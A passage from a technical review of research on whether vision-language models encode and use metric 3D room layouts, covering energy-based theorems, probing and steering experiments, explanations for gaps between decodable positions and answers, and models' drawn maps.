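The theorem requires the features to vary by a set amount in several independent directions, since otherwise all the objects could collapse to a single point with zero energy. Under that condition, the main directions of variation in the lowest-energy features are the smoothest eigenvectors. In the three-object example, the first useful eigenvector gives the positions 0, 0.33 and 3 in the last row of the table. The order is right, but the middle object is a ninth of the way along the line instead of a third.

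The second theorem explains how these eigenvectors could become coordinates. As the number of objects grows without limit and the kernel width shrinks slowly enough, the eigenvectors approach smooth functions of position. For objects spread evenly through a unit cube, the first three functions are $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(\pi y)$ and $\cos(\pi z)$, or mixtures of them. Each cosine rises or falls steadily from one side of the cube to the other, so it preserves the order of objects along its axis.

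Even in this limit, the spacing is wrong. An object a tenth of the way across the cube is only about 2.4% of the way along the cosine's range. A decoder could use the formula to correct this, but if someone read the eigenvectors directly as coordinates, objects near the walls would appear closer together than they are.

The experiments are also far from the limit of unlimited objects, since each scene has only 3 to 12. Wang and Gao set the kernel width to half the median distance between a scene's objects, which doesn't shrink as the scene gains objects. Their objects all stand on the floor, so on a square floor the third function is a combination of x and y, not height.

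Real rooms depart further from the theorem, which assumes evenly placed objects, because people push furniture against walls and group chairs around tables. Room shape also matters. In a corridor more than twice as long as it is wide, the second-smoothest pattern is another wave along its length, and the width appears only in a later pattern.

Setting the kernel width separately for each scene also removes absolute scale from the measure. If a room and all its distances double in size, $\tau$ doubles too and every weight stays the same. The measure therefore can't distinguish a room where a table is 2 m from a chair from a copy twice as large where they are 4 m apart. Wang and Gao's steering test has the same limitation because they normalised its coordinates for each scene.

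The first theorem also doesn't show what a pretrained model has learned, because it describes the features with the lowest energy, and ordinary training doesn't minimise this energy. The measured ratios and correlations support at most a rough map of neighbours. Wang and Gao acknowledge part of this by restricting their study to topology and leaving absolute distances to future work.

### The steering test

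Wang and Gao present a steering experiment as evidence that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses this subspace. They trained a linear probe at layer 12 to predict an object's normalised coordinates from its hidden state. They then used the probe's weights to compute the vector that should raise the object's predicted x-coordinate by a given amount without changing the others. They added this vector to the object's visual tokens in 15 cases, three objects in each of five scenes, and applied the probe again.

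Adding a vector intended to shift the prediction by 0.30 moved it by 0.09 on average. A control vector of the same length moved it by 0.001. Across four strengths, the prediction moved in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for the control.

Both results follow largely from how the vectors were built. Wang and Gao chose the first vector because it changes the probe's prediction and the control because the probe can't detect it. They then measured the probe's prediction again, not the model's answer, so the experiment would have produced much the same pattern even if the model had ignored this direction when answering. In *SpatialProbe*, Yang and colleagues compare diagnostic studies and likewise credit Wang and Gao's with testing for positions, but not with editing them to see whether the answers change.

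A stronger test would move the represented position of the purple sphere away from the magenta cube and ask the model again which object is closer to the cube. Kang and colleagues ran such tests for positions in the picture. Wang and Gao would need to do the same for positions in the scene, and to move an object so that its place on the floor changes but the left-to-right order in the frames stays the same.

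### Training with the energy as a penalty

Wang and Gao then used Dirichlet energy to train the models. They fine-tuned the middle layers on synthetic scenes for 500 steps, computing the energy from the objects' true 3D positions and adding it, multiplied by a penalty weight, to the usual loss for wrong answers. They used VSI-Bench and MindCube to compare this method with three alternatives: training on the questions alone, adding a penalty based on distances in the picture, and training the model to write out the coordinates as text.

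| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VSI-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MindCube | InternVL3-8B, VSI-Bench | InternVL3-8B, MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 29.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| Penalty from picture distances | 28.7 | 39.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 |
| Coordinates as text | 28.8 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 43.1 |
| Penalty from 3D positions | 35.6 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 51.7 |

The comparison with picture distances is the most convincing part of the study. The two penalties differ only in which distances they use, yet only the one using 3D distances helped. Qwen improved most on relative direction, where its score on easy questions rose from 47.9 to 60.0, and on absolute distance, where its score rose from 19.5 to 28.9. Its counting score barely changed.

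The training gave the models the true coordinates, so the gains suggest that a layout in the middle layers is useful, not that the models had one before training. An improvement in absolute distance isn't evidence of a metric map, because the penalty contains no units.

The size of the benefit is uncertain too. On VSI-Bench, Qwen scored below the constant-guessing baseline of 34.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and only slightly above it with the penalty. Wang and Gao report no scores for the models before fine-tuning. SenseNova-SI's developers measured 42.1 for the original InternVL3-8B, almost the same as the model's 42.4 with the penalty. The settings may have differed, but on VSI-Bench the penalty may mostly have prevented damage from training on coloured shapes. On MindCube, SenseNova-SI's developers measured 41.5 for the original model, so the rise to 51.7 looks more like a real gain.

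The reported scores also contain inconsistencies. The overall VSI-Bench figure counts relative direction three times, once per difficulty level. Weighting the benchmark's eight tasks equally would reduce Qwen's gain from 6.3 points to about 5. For InternVL3, the paper lists an absolute-distance score of 80.8 even without the penalty, which is implausible next to the 40.0 that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached with an agent system.

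Both models did worse when the penalty was too strong. Qwen scored 35.6 with a penalty weight of 3 but 28.6 with a weight of 9, which is below its score without any penalty. InternVL3 did best with a weight of 1 and fell to 37.2 at 3 and 35.8 at 9. An appendix gives the weight behind Qwen's main result as 0.3, but the paper's comparison of weights lists a score of only 29.5 for that setting, so it is unclear which weight produced the gain.

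Three more theorems give reasons to expect the penalty to help. The third states that, in the same limit of many objects, a linear function of the ideal features can answer simple questions such as which of two objects is further left. The fourth states that learning such a function takes fewer examples when only three directions matter instead of several thousand. Both assume that training has already produced the ideal features. The fifth states that a small penalty reduces spatial errors if the changes that lower the energy also tend to lower those errors. Only an experiment can establish whether that condition holds, although Wang and Gao describe the result as a guarantee.

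The penalty actually used in training divides the energy by the sum of all squared differences between the objects' vectors, so scaling the vectors doesn't change it. This ratio is lowest when all the variation lies along one direction, the smoothest eigenvector, so the penalty on its own would squeeze the objects onto a line. The first theorem avoids this by requiring variation in several directions. In training, only the ordinary loss for wrong answers can enforce that requirement, and the paper doesn't show that it does.

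### What would establish a metric link

A metric link between hidden states and physical space requires a decoder that converts those states into positions in metres. Researchers would train it on one set of real rooms, then apply it unchanged to new rooms. They could measure positions from the first camera position and align the axes with that camera's direction. They would then not need to rotate, shift or rescale the result to fit each new room.

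Aligning the predicted layout to the true one separately for each room can hide most of the error. Three objects on a floor plan have six coordinates, and the alignment fits four parameters (two for shift, one for rotation and one for scale), so even a poor layout of three objects can look good. The alignment hides less error in rooms with many objects, but it still supplies the scale, which a metric decoder should recover itself.

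Results should include an error in metres as well as a correlation. A decoder that halves every distance would place a lamp 2 m away when it is 4 m away, but its positions would still correlate perfectly with the true ones. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) reports a less extreme case in models' output layouts. In one indoor scene, Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.7 for structure but only 5.3 for metric accuracy, with an average position error of 1.82 m.

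A decoder with low error may still be relying on typical room layouts it has learned, so researchers should also test it on hidden states from blank or mismatched videos. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a probe can be without this check. A probe of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states predicted with 94% accuracy whether the correct answer was "above" or "below". Yet the model answered about as well with a grey rectangle (59.6%) as with the real picture (58.5%), because it strongly favoured "above".

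The choice of decoder is harder to settle. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a small neural network recovered 75.7% of the cells of an 11 by 11 grid world from an agent's hidden states, while a linear probe recovered 39.1%. A linear probe could therefore miss a map that is encoded nonlinearly. But a more flexible decoder can compute more of the layout itself instead of reading it from the hidden states, so it needs stricter controls, such as the random labels that Hewitt and Liang used.

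### How close existing decoders come

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) reports one of the cleaner tests, though in artificial scenes. Dan used a single linear decoder to predict the ground positions of 7,002 objects in 1,252 rendered scenes from the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B, always testing it on scenes left out of its training. At layer 16, the decoder explained 93% of the variance in depth and 94% in sideways position. The figures for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B were slightly lower, at 89% and 91%.

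Dan also trained decoders on exact measurements of each object's outline in the picture, without hidden states. A linear decoder explained 87% of the variance in depth and 96% in sideways position, and a more flexible one explained 95% and 98%. The hidden states therefore made depth easier to read with a linear function, but they contained no more information about the layout than the picture measurements did. When Dan used the decoded positions to judge statements about the scenes, the answers were right 80.2% of the time with positions from the hidden states and 87.8% with positions from the linear picture decoder.

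This is good evidence that the information needed for a layout reaches the language model, but weaker evidence that the model has worked out the layout, because the decoder may be what converts positions in the image to positions on the floor. Each scene was also a single image of plain shapes on a grey plane, with positions in the renderer's units. In a real room, furniture varies in shape and some objects stand on shelves and tables, and a video requires the model to combine views.

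Probes have recovered depth order from real photographs. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B to identify which of two objects was closer. The probe's accuracy was above 97.3% throughout the language model's layers on rendered scenes, and between 82.9% and 91.7% on photographs. Replacing the image sharply reduced accuracy, so the probe was not relying on the question alone. However, it recovered only which object was nearer, not by how many metres.

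Other kinds of network have been tested in real rooms with metric targets. *Phoenix* (2026), which trains a vision encoder for robots, trained a depth decoder on video from 612 scanned scenes and tested it on 69 others. *Gen4U* (2026) estimated depth from a video generator's unchanged features, and its average relative error was 7.5% on ScanNet, a collection of scanned indoor scenes. *Gen4U* also ran a separate test on the camera's motion, which a decoder needs as well as depth to combine several frames into one map.

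Some multimodal language models learn real-scale geometry when trained for it. *GAP-MLLM* (2026) trains a model to give the 3D coordinates of any chosen pixel at real-world scale, measured from the first frame. *Cambrian-P* (2026) adds a small output network and two learned tokens for the camera's pose, and reports the lowest path error on ScanNet among systems that process video as it arrives. *Dual-Pathway Geometry-Aware MLLM for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) trains extra tokens to carry depth and 3D structure copied from specialist networks. The resulting depth maps and point clouds look close to their targets in four indoor examples.

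*Loc3R-VLM* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct the layout of the whole scene. The researchers tested how well the model could work out where someone is standing from a verbal description, using 719 examples from 67 ScanNet scenes. They rotated and shifted the results to match the true coordinates but did not rescale them, so errors in scale still counted.

These four systems show that the architecture can carry metric information, but not whether an ordinary model does, because their training supplied the coordinates, depth or camera poses that a decoder would look for. No published study seems to have met all the conditions with an unmodified multimodal language model. Yin and colleagues came closest by testing an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL on indoor videos, but they didn't decode a floor plan. The missing experiment could use the scene split from *Phoenix*, with the centre of each piece of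 furniture as the decoding target and position error measured in metres.

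## When the model holds a position but does not use it

A probe that recovered the position of every object in a room to the centimetre would show that the hidden states contain the layout, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. Three claims about a position need separate evidence. The position is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden states of new examples. It is sufficient to change the answer if editing only the position in the hidden states makes the model answer as though the object had moved. It is necessary if removing it from the hidden states makes the answers worse.

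A hypothetical model answers whether a lamp is to the left or right of a chair. Its hidden state has two numbers, $p$ and $q$. An early layer sets $p$ to −1 when the lamp is on the left and to +1 when it is on the right. The later layers use only $q$, which is always 1 and always produces the answer "right". If the lamp is on the right in 70% of rooms, the model scores 70%. A probe can decode the lamp's position from $p$ every time. But changing $p$ from +1 to −1 doesn't change the answer, so $p$ is not sufficient to control it, and setting $p$ to 0 leaves the score at 70%, so $p$ is not necessary for that score.

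Suppose the model stores the position twice, as $p$ and $r$, and answers "right" when $p+r$ is positive and "left" when it is negative. For a lamp on the left, both are −1. Setting $p$ to 5 raises the sum to 4, so a strong edit to $p$ is sufficient to change the answer. Setting $p$ to 0 leaves the sum at −1, so $p$ is not necessary for a correct answer. When removing a stored position does little harm, the model may have a second copy.

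Even when an edit raises accuracy, it may not have uncovered spatial knowledge that the model had but wasn't using. Liao and colleagues amplified the signal for vertical direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which raised its accuracy on above-or-below questions from 59% to 79%. When they replaced the pictures with grey rectangles, the same edit still added 19 points, compared with 21 with the pictures, so it had improved the answers without making them depend more on the picture.

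Another way to test sufficiency is to change the position information at its source. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) left every pixel in place and mirrored only the column positions that the vision encoder assigns to patches. The three models then gave the same answer as they did for a truly mirrored photograph on 84.3% to 93.2% of left-or-right questions. Part of the effect is disruption, since shifting the columns by half the picture's width also reversed most answers. But random reorderings of the columns reversed 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers when they swapped the order of the two objects than when they kept it. Mirroring the position markers inside the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of answers.

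### What 18 models hold and what they answer

In *SpatialProbe*, Yang and colleagues tested all three claims on 18 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their 7,556 questions are about computer-generated images of objects on a table. Some ask about position (left or right, near or far, above or below), and some ask which way an object or one of its parts faces. Others ask whether two blocks made of small cubes would fit together without rotation.

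The researchers trained linear probes at four places between the picture and the answer, always testing them on objects that were not in the training questions. To compare questions with different numbers of options $K$, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

With two options, 75% correct gives a score of 50. The table shows averages over all models. Its last two columns come from editing experiments and show the effect of each edit in percentage points, minus the effect of a random edit of the same size.

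| Where | Position | Orientation | Shape fit | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's visual tokens, entering the language model | 87.7 | 48.6 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Object's visual tokens, in a later layer | 93.9 | 58.1 | 19.6 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Object's name in the question | 86.1 | 52.4 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Last token before the answer | 84.5 | 54.0 | 4.3 | 25.4 | 1.2 |
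| The model's own answers | 51 | 15 | 0 | | |

The models' answers about position and orientation were far less accurate than the probes, except on left-or-right questions, where the two matched. The probes could barely decode shape fit anywhere, and the little they detected was mostly whether a block had the wrong rotation rather than the wrong shape.

The above-or-below questions show the gap most clearly. A cube at the back of a table can appear higher in the picture than a cube that is actually above it. The models answered correctly 90.0% of the time when the upper cube also appeared higher in the picture, but only 34.8% of the time when it appeared lower, which is worse than guessing. The probes were 81% to 96% accurate in both cases, so the hidden states contained the 3D relation even though the answers mostly followed height in the picture.

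The comparison somewhat favours the probes. For the visual-token probes, the researchers specified which tokens covered the object, whereas the model has to find the object itself. They also trained each probe on labelled examples of a single type of question. The last-token result is stronger evidence because the probe had no such help finding the object, and it still scored 84.5 on position.

### Imagining a movement or a rotation

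Yang and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states change when the question describes an action, such as moving a mug 30 cm to the left. A trial counted as a success only if the probe detected the new position after this description and the old position after a description of an action that shouldn't change the answer. They then subtracted the success rate for described actions on a different object, to correct for cases where the probe reacted to the words alone.

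For movements, the resulting score was 12.2 points at the object's name and 27.6 at the last token. It was 0.3 in the object's visual tokens, even though the description came before the image. The model seems to update the position in the text of the question and leave its representation of the image unchanged.

For rotations, the score was 0.1 in the visual tokens, 0.6 at the object's name and 4.7 at the last token. Yang and colleagues conclude that a described rotation updates none of these representations. At the object's name, the description shifted the hidden state in almost exactly the same direction as a movement that left the answer unchanged, so the model had apparently recorded that something had happened to the object, but not what.

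The answers fit this account. The models often treated any rotation as a half turn. Adding the object's starting orientation to the question raised accuracy by 50.7 points for 180-degree rotations but lowered it by 3.3 points for 90-degree ones. With the starting orientation given, 48.6% of the answers about 90-degree rotations named the direction opposite to the starting one.

### Editing the positions

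To test use, Yang and colleagues changed the part of a hidden state $h$ that distinguishes the possible answers:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\Pi(t-h)$$

Here $t$ is a target vector, $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, and $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the average hidden states for the different answers differ. Suppose the average hidden state is (−1, 0) for "left" and (1, 0) for "right", so $\Pi$ keeps only the first number, and an object on the left has the hidden state (−0.8, 3). For the sufficiency test, the target is the average for "right", and a strength of 1.5 changes the first number to −0.8 + 1.5 × 1.8 = 1.9. For the necessity test, the target is the average over both answers and the strength is 1, so the hidden state becomes (0, 3) and no longer favours either side.

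Position passed the sufficiency test, but where the edits worked depended on the question. Editing the visual tokens shifted above-or-below answers by about 37 points. Editing at the object's name shifted left-or-right answers by 14.8 points and near-or-far answers by 24.4 points. Edits to the visual tokens also shifted answers about a whole object's orientation by about 15 points, but this shift fell to 4.9 points after the question described an operation. Answers about the orientation of a part, such as a handle, shifted by less than 2 points.

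The necessity results are much weaker, at no more than 6.4 points for any type of question. The models may hold a second copy of the position, as the toy model does. In experiments with coloured squares by Cui, Prakash and colleagues, some models could partly rebuild positions after the researchers had removed them from the visual tokens. Alternatively, the models may rely little on this information. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it edits one place in the model at a time.

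The study has several limits. The scenes are synthetic, and the main probes are linear, although small neural networks did no better on shape fit or described rotations. Most questions show only one image, so the study doesn't test memory for objects that have left the view. Yang and colleagues could read hidden states only in open models, and GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, completed more than twice as many of their robot tasks as the best open model. The gap between what a model holds and what it answers may therefore be smaller in the strongest models.

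### Explanation one: the position does not reach the answer

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, attribute the gap to failed routing, meaning that the information reaches the end of the network but doesn't determine which word the model outputs. Their test images show a set of blue points and a set of red points that differ by a shift, a change of scale or a rotation. A typical question asks which way the red points should move to match the blue ones. The images contain no furniture or other familiar objects, so a model can't guess from typical arrangements.

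Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 47% to 52%, which is close to guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 77% to 83%, and people scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight question groups. Yet probes at the token where the open models produce their answers distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy. When a model was wrong, the correct word was typically its second-ranked answer.

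The language part of these models could also solve the problem when given the points' coordinates as text instead of a picture. On the simplest layout, this change raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 47% to 89% when it was asked whether the sets were aligned, and from 41% to 85% when it was asked for a direction.

To locate the fault, Gazak and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of each model on 1,000 examples. Training only the last few layers of the language model recovered −3% to 17% of the improvement from training all of its layers, while training only the earlier layers recovered 96% to 102%. The vision encoder's features barely changed, so the improvement did not come from better visual perception of the points. The researchers conclude that training reorganised existing information into a form the last layers could use to answer.

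This is good evidence that the fault lies before the last layers, but it doesn't show exactly where, because "the earlier layers" in LLaVA-OneVision are the first 23 of 28. Training may also have taught those layers to make a new comparison, instead of letting later layers use one they already made. The narrow transfer makes this plausible. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training only on images with an ordinary x–y grid lowered accuracy on direction questions about polar grids from 51% to 26%, because the model answered with directions from the wrong grid. Training on a thousand examples of rotations left its accuracy on rotation at chance.

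### Explanation two: the position reaches the answer only under some conditions

Wang and Xu argue that how an object's encoded location affects the answer depends on the layer, the token and the wording of the prompt. They steered ten open models by moving the encoded location to another quarter of the picture. Steering at the object's name had almost no effect in the earliest layers, although those layers already encoded the location. It worked only from the middle layers on.

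The effect of steering depended heavily on the prompt. When the models were told to answer with a letter only, steering changed the next-token choice in all ten. When "Let's think step by step" was added, the effect fell below 1 percentage point in eight models. Telling the models to describe where they saw the object restored the effect in all ten, by 2 to 40 points.

The drop under step-by-step prompts is partly due to timing. After such a prompt, a model normally starts an explanation, so its preference among the answer letters at that moment is a poor guide to its eventual answer. Wang and Xu checked this in three models by letting them write their reasoning first and then steering just before the answer letter. The intended letter's score rose in all three. In three models that could still answer reasonably well after reasoning, steering toward wrong locations also lowered final accuracy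 by 13 to 16 points, so the location still influenced their answers.

The effect could also appear at a different token. In InternVL3-8B, steering the object's name changed the answer by 11 points at layer 12, while steering the last token of the prompt changed it by 46 points at layer 20. This supports the claim that there are several routes. It doesn't establish which one a model uses without intervention, because Wang and Xu inserted vectors much stronger than the natural signal. The Janus-Pro-7B results also call for caution, because steering shifted the model's next-token choice by 40 points under the descriptive prompt but didn't change the accuracy of its full answers.

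Step-by-step prompts can't explain the gap in *SpatialProbe* at all, since those models answered directly with a letter.

### Explanation three: word associations replace the position

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, argue that models lose spatial relations while combining words into a summary. They wrote captions, usually of five short sentences, from labelled photographs and changed one relation in each, for example from "on" to "beneath". A probe trained on the original captions then had to identify the new relation. Its score was its accuracy minus the accuracy expected from guessing, with a maximum of 0.938.

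The text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represented the relation word but mostly lost it from the summary vector for the whole caption. The score was 0.930 at the relation word itself but 0.070 in the summary vector, compared with 0.372 for a simple count of the words in the caption. The summary vector kept colour words much better, scoring 0.312 compared with 0.332 for the word count.

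These results don't directly show how a multimodal language model represents the layout of a room. Garg and Shani changed only captions, never pictures, so their probes identified words rather than positions. CLIP's text encoder also compresses a caption into one vector, whereas a language model can attend to every earlier token. Part of the loss comes from this compression, since the score rose to 0.487 when the input was only the edited sentence, but it was still about half the word-count score of 0.938. A vector that summarizes a caption poorly is also not evidence that word associations have replaced the spatial relation.

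Liao and colleagues provide better evidence for that. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered above-or-below questions no better with the pictures than with grey rectangles. With both answers weighted equally, it scored about 70% in either case, whereas always giving the same answer would score 50%. Its preference for "above" therefore can't fully explain its answers. The wording must also have helped, presumably because the names of objects suggest which is usually on top.

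The same study found a failure that none of the three explanations covers well. On questions about front and behind, the model scored 31% with the picture and 45% without it, while a probe identified the correct answer 77% of the time. The model was using the picture, but in a way that made its answers worse. Replacing "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther" didn't fix this. Yet the model answered depth questions from two other benchmarks correctly, so the problem seems specific to this type of question.

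A model may also encode both objects' positions but fail to identify which object the question asks about. Song and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes the object to be located from the reference object. When they strengthened it, Pixtral answered both questions correctly in 72.3% of pairs such as "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?", up from 69.1%. The gain is small, but most of the errors remaining in Cui and colleagues' mirroring experiments were also cases where the model gave the same relation whichever object they asked about.

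### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about the same model and the same questions:

| Test | Failed routing | Conditional use | Word associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token before the answer | Finds the position | Finds it, at least under some prompts | Finds only the usual arrangement |
| Change the instructions | Answers stay poor | Answers improve under some prompts | Answers still follow the usual arrangement |
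| Replace the picture with a blank one | Little change, since answers were near chance | Accuracy falls under the prompts that worked | Little change, with accuracy above chance |
| Show an unusual arrangement, such as a lamp under a table | Errors in no particular direction | Errors depend on the prompt | Errors follow the usual arrangement |

The results suggest different causes for different properties. Position remains decodable up to the last token in *SpatialProbe*, so the models have not lost it. Information about shape fit falls from about 20 to about 5 before the object's name, which looks like a loss, though nothing links it to word associations. Failed routing fits the near-random choices in *Sophon*. It fits the above-or-below errors less well, because a score of 34.8% means the models were systematically choosing the wrong answer. A competing cue, height in the picture, probably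 outweighed the correct relation.

A direct comparison would run all four tests on one model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an obvious candidate because Yang, Gazak, Wang, Liao and their colleagues have all studied it. The comparison should also swap hidden states between pictures, as in *From Perception to Integration* (2026). That study used only pairs of pictures for which the model had answered correctly, and compared the effect of states from a picture with a different answer to that of control states.

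The comparison should also vary the answer format. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models which of nine cells of a photograph contained an object, and changed only how the options described the cells. Accuracy fell substantially when the options used coordinates. When the question gave the coordinates instead and asked what was there, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A model that holds an object's position can therefore still fail because the options describe that position in an unfamiliar way.

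## Maps that a model draws when asked

Probing and steering work only on open models. A simpler method, which works on any model, is to show the model a video of a room, ask it to write down where everything is, and compare this stated map with the true layout. The map is easy to read and score, but the model may have produced it in the same unknown way as its other answers.

### The grid experiment of December 2024

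In *Thinking in Space*, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro place objects on the 10 by 10 grid described earlier, and told it which categories to include. Supplying the categories made the test depend less on recognising objects and more on placing them.

To score a map, the researchers measured the distance between each pair of categories in grid units, using the two closest objects if a category had several. They counted a distance as correct if it was within one unit of the distance on the true map.

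| True distance in grid units | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video-72B | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–2.1 | 64% | 59% | 16% |
| 2.1–3.3 | 48% | 45% | 24% |
| 3.3–4.4 | 35% | 42% | 25% |
| 4.4–5.5 | 35% | 30% | 29% |
| 5.5–6.6 | 28% | 15% | 24% |
| 6.6–7.8 | 12% | 23% | 23% |
| 7.8–8.9 | 6% | 16% | 15% |
| 8.9–10.0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The last column shows the chance that two objects in random cells would meet the same criterion, calculated for a true distance in the middle of each range. These figures are not from the study.

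Yang and colleagues concluded that the model forms "a series of local world models" instead of a single global one. The figures show that it placed neighbouring objects far better than chance. But the scoring favours short distances, because it allows the same one-unit error whether objects are two units apart or nine. A perfectly consistent map that drew every distance 20% too short would be off by 0.4 units at a distance of 2, which counts as correct, and by 1.8 units at a distance of 9, which counts as wrong. A single shrunken map would therefore produce the same kind of decline in accuracy with distance as a set of disconnected local ones.

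Gemini's long-range scores may reflect such shrinking. Beyond 6.6 units it did worse than random placement, which suggests a systematic error. The simplest would be drawing distant objects too close together. A score based on the ratios between distances could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether drawing the map improves the answer

Yang and colleagues then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to draw a map before answering questions about relative distance, such as which of four objects is closest to the stove. This time the prompt listed only the categories in the question.

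| Map | Accuracy on relative distance |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| The model's own, 10 by 10 | 56% |
| The model's own, 20 by 20 | 54% |
| True map, 10 by 10 | 66% |
| True map, 20 by 20 | 78% |

The gain of 10 points is encouraging but uncertain. All the scores are multiples of 2%, so they may come from the researchers' small test set, which has 50 questions per task. If so, the gain amounts to five questions. Of two open models tested later, LLaVA-Video-72B improved from 36% to 42%, while the smaller LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 40% to 32%.

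Even with the true map, a third of the answers were wrong on the coarser grid. Part of the reason is that the questions are about the distance between the closest points of two objects, but the map gives only their centres. The grid may also be too coarse to separate the answer options, which can differ by as little as 15 cm in smaller rooms. In a room 5 m across, each cell is 50 cm wide.

Reasoning in words did not help in the same way. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered Gemini's average on VSI-Bench by about 4%, as did a method in which the model drafts several plans and votes on them. Taking the majority answer from five reasoned attempts lowered it by 1.1%. Scores for estimating object size and room size dropped most, by 8% to 21%. On a general video benchmark, the step-by-step prompt raised the score from 77.2 to 79.8. These results come from a 2024 model and don't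 establish how written reasoning affects models since trained to do it.

The benefit of a map also depends on the question. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* (2025) tested eight models on panoramic images. Drawing a map first improved object counting in all of them, by 2% to 15%, but seven of the eight did better on relative direction without one. Objects are easy to count from a list of positions, but working out a direction from it takes further steps, and a single misplaced object can reverse the answer.

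### Stated maps in 2026

Newer models still draw distorted maps. Dan asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, to give the ground positions of 4 to 8 plain objects in a single rendered picture. The models could choose their own coordinates, so Dan shifted, rotated and scaled each map to fit the true layout as closely as possible.

The maps mostly put the objects in the right order of depth, but they compressed depth relative to width. A picture does the same, because the floor appears flattened when the camera looks across it. Dan therefore compared each map with a "picture-plane copy", which simply takes the point where each object touches the ground in the picture and treats it as a position on a floor plan. If $m$ is the depth-to-width ratio of the model's map and $c$ that of the copy, both relative to the true layout, the constancy index is

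$$\frac{\ln(m/c)}{\ln(1/c)}$$

A map as flat as the picture has an index of 0, and an undistorted map has an index of 1. In scenes of medium difficulty, the copy and GPT-5.5's maps both kept 0.61 of the true ratio, compared with 0.63 for Gemini's maps and 0.83 for Opus 5.5's. The typical index was about 0 for GPT-5.5, 0.07 for Gemini and 0.60 for Opus. Dan notes that people viewing real scenes also correct only part of the compression, with an index of roughly 0.5.

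In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested maps of larger spaces. A model explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects and wrote a map after every step. In one version it saw pictures, and in the other it read descriptions such as "front-left and near". The score for the final map combined the objects' positions, the directions between them and the way each one faced. GPT-5.2 scored 32.2 with pictures and 80.0 with descriptions of the same rooms, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.1 and 81.4. The maps drawn from pictures were weakest on which way the objects faced, with GPT-5.2 scoring 20.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.2%. Guessing among four directions would score 25%.

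### What a good map would have to prove

Suppose a model draws an accurate map of a room from a video. To conclude that it remembered the layout and used it, we need four premises:

1. The map is more accurate than one the model could draw from the names of the objects alone.
2. The model had worked out the layout before anyone asked for a map.
3. The written map matches that internal layout.
4. The model uses the same layout when it answers other questions.

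The map's accuracy supports only the first claim, and only when compared with a map the model draws without the video (a blind baseline), since a model can guess part of a layout from what rooms are usually like. Yang and colleagues gave the model the categories but did not report how accurate a map it could draw from them alone.

### The map may be composed on request

As with any other question, a model can work out each object's position from the frames in its cache after reading the request, so it need not have formed a layout earlier.

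To draw an accurate map, a model must combine views taken from different positions. This shows that it can compute a layout, but not that it had one in memory. A better test of memory is to decode a room layout from the hidden states of the visual tokens. A request that comes after the video cannot change those states, so a layout decoded from them must have been there before the request. Another test is to delete the frames before asking for the map.

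Maps built from a model's answers show where in an image the model takes an object to be. *AnswerMap* (2026) similarly warns that such a map "could be confabulation" and proposes two checks that don't require the object's true position. First, when the model points at the object, the point should fall where the map's values are high. Second, removing the region the map identifies should change a correct answer more often than removing a random region of the same size.

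Both checks could be adapted to rooms. A model that puts the lamp 4 m from the chair on its map should give about the same distance when asked directly. Removing the frames that show the lamp should make its position on the map less accurate and leave most other objects' positions unchanged. Passing both checks would show that the map depends on the video and agrees with the model's other answers, but not when the model worked out the layout.

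### The grid may be too coarse

A model might encode that a lamp is 20 cm closer than a plant but have to put both in the same row of cells, so the map would show less spatial detail than the model encodes.

Rounding does matter, since doubling the number of cells along each side raised accuracy with the true maps from 66% to 78%. But accuracy with Gemini's own maps was 56% on the coarser grid and 54% on the finer one. If Gemini had known the objects' positions more precisely than the coarser grid could record, the finer grid should have helped. Its errors in placing objects were probably larger than the cells.

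Newer work supports the same conclusion. The rooms in *Theory of Space* were built on a grid, so a written map could record every position exactly. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the true map in this format, accuracy on the spatial questions rose to about 95%, so the format contained enough information to answer most of them. The models in Dan's study could choose their own coordinates and still compressed depth. If a grid might still be too coarse, researchers can request the map again on finer grids until it stops improving.

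### Writing may fail where the memory is sound

If the third premise fails, a model can look worse than it is, just as people who can walk through their home in the dark may draw a poor floor plan of it.

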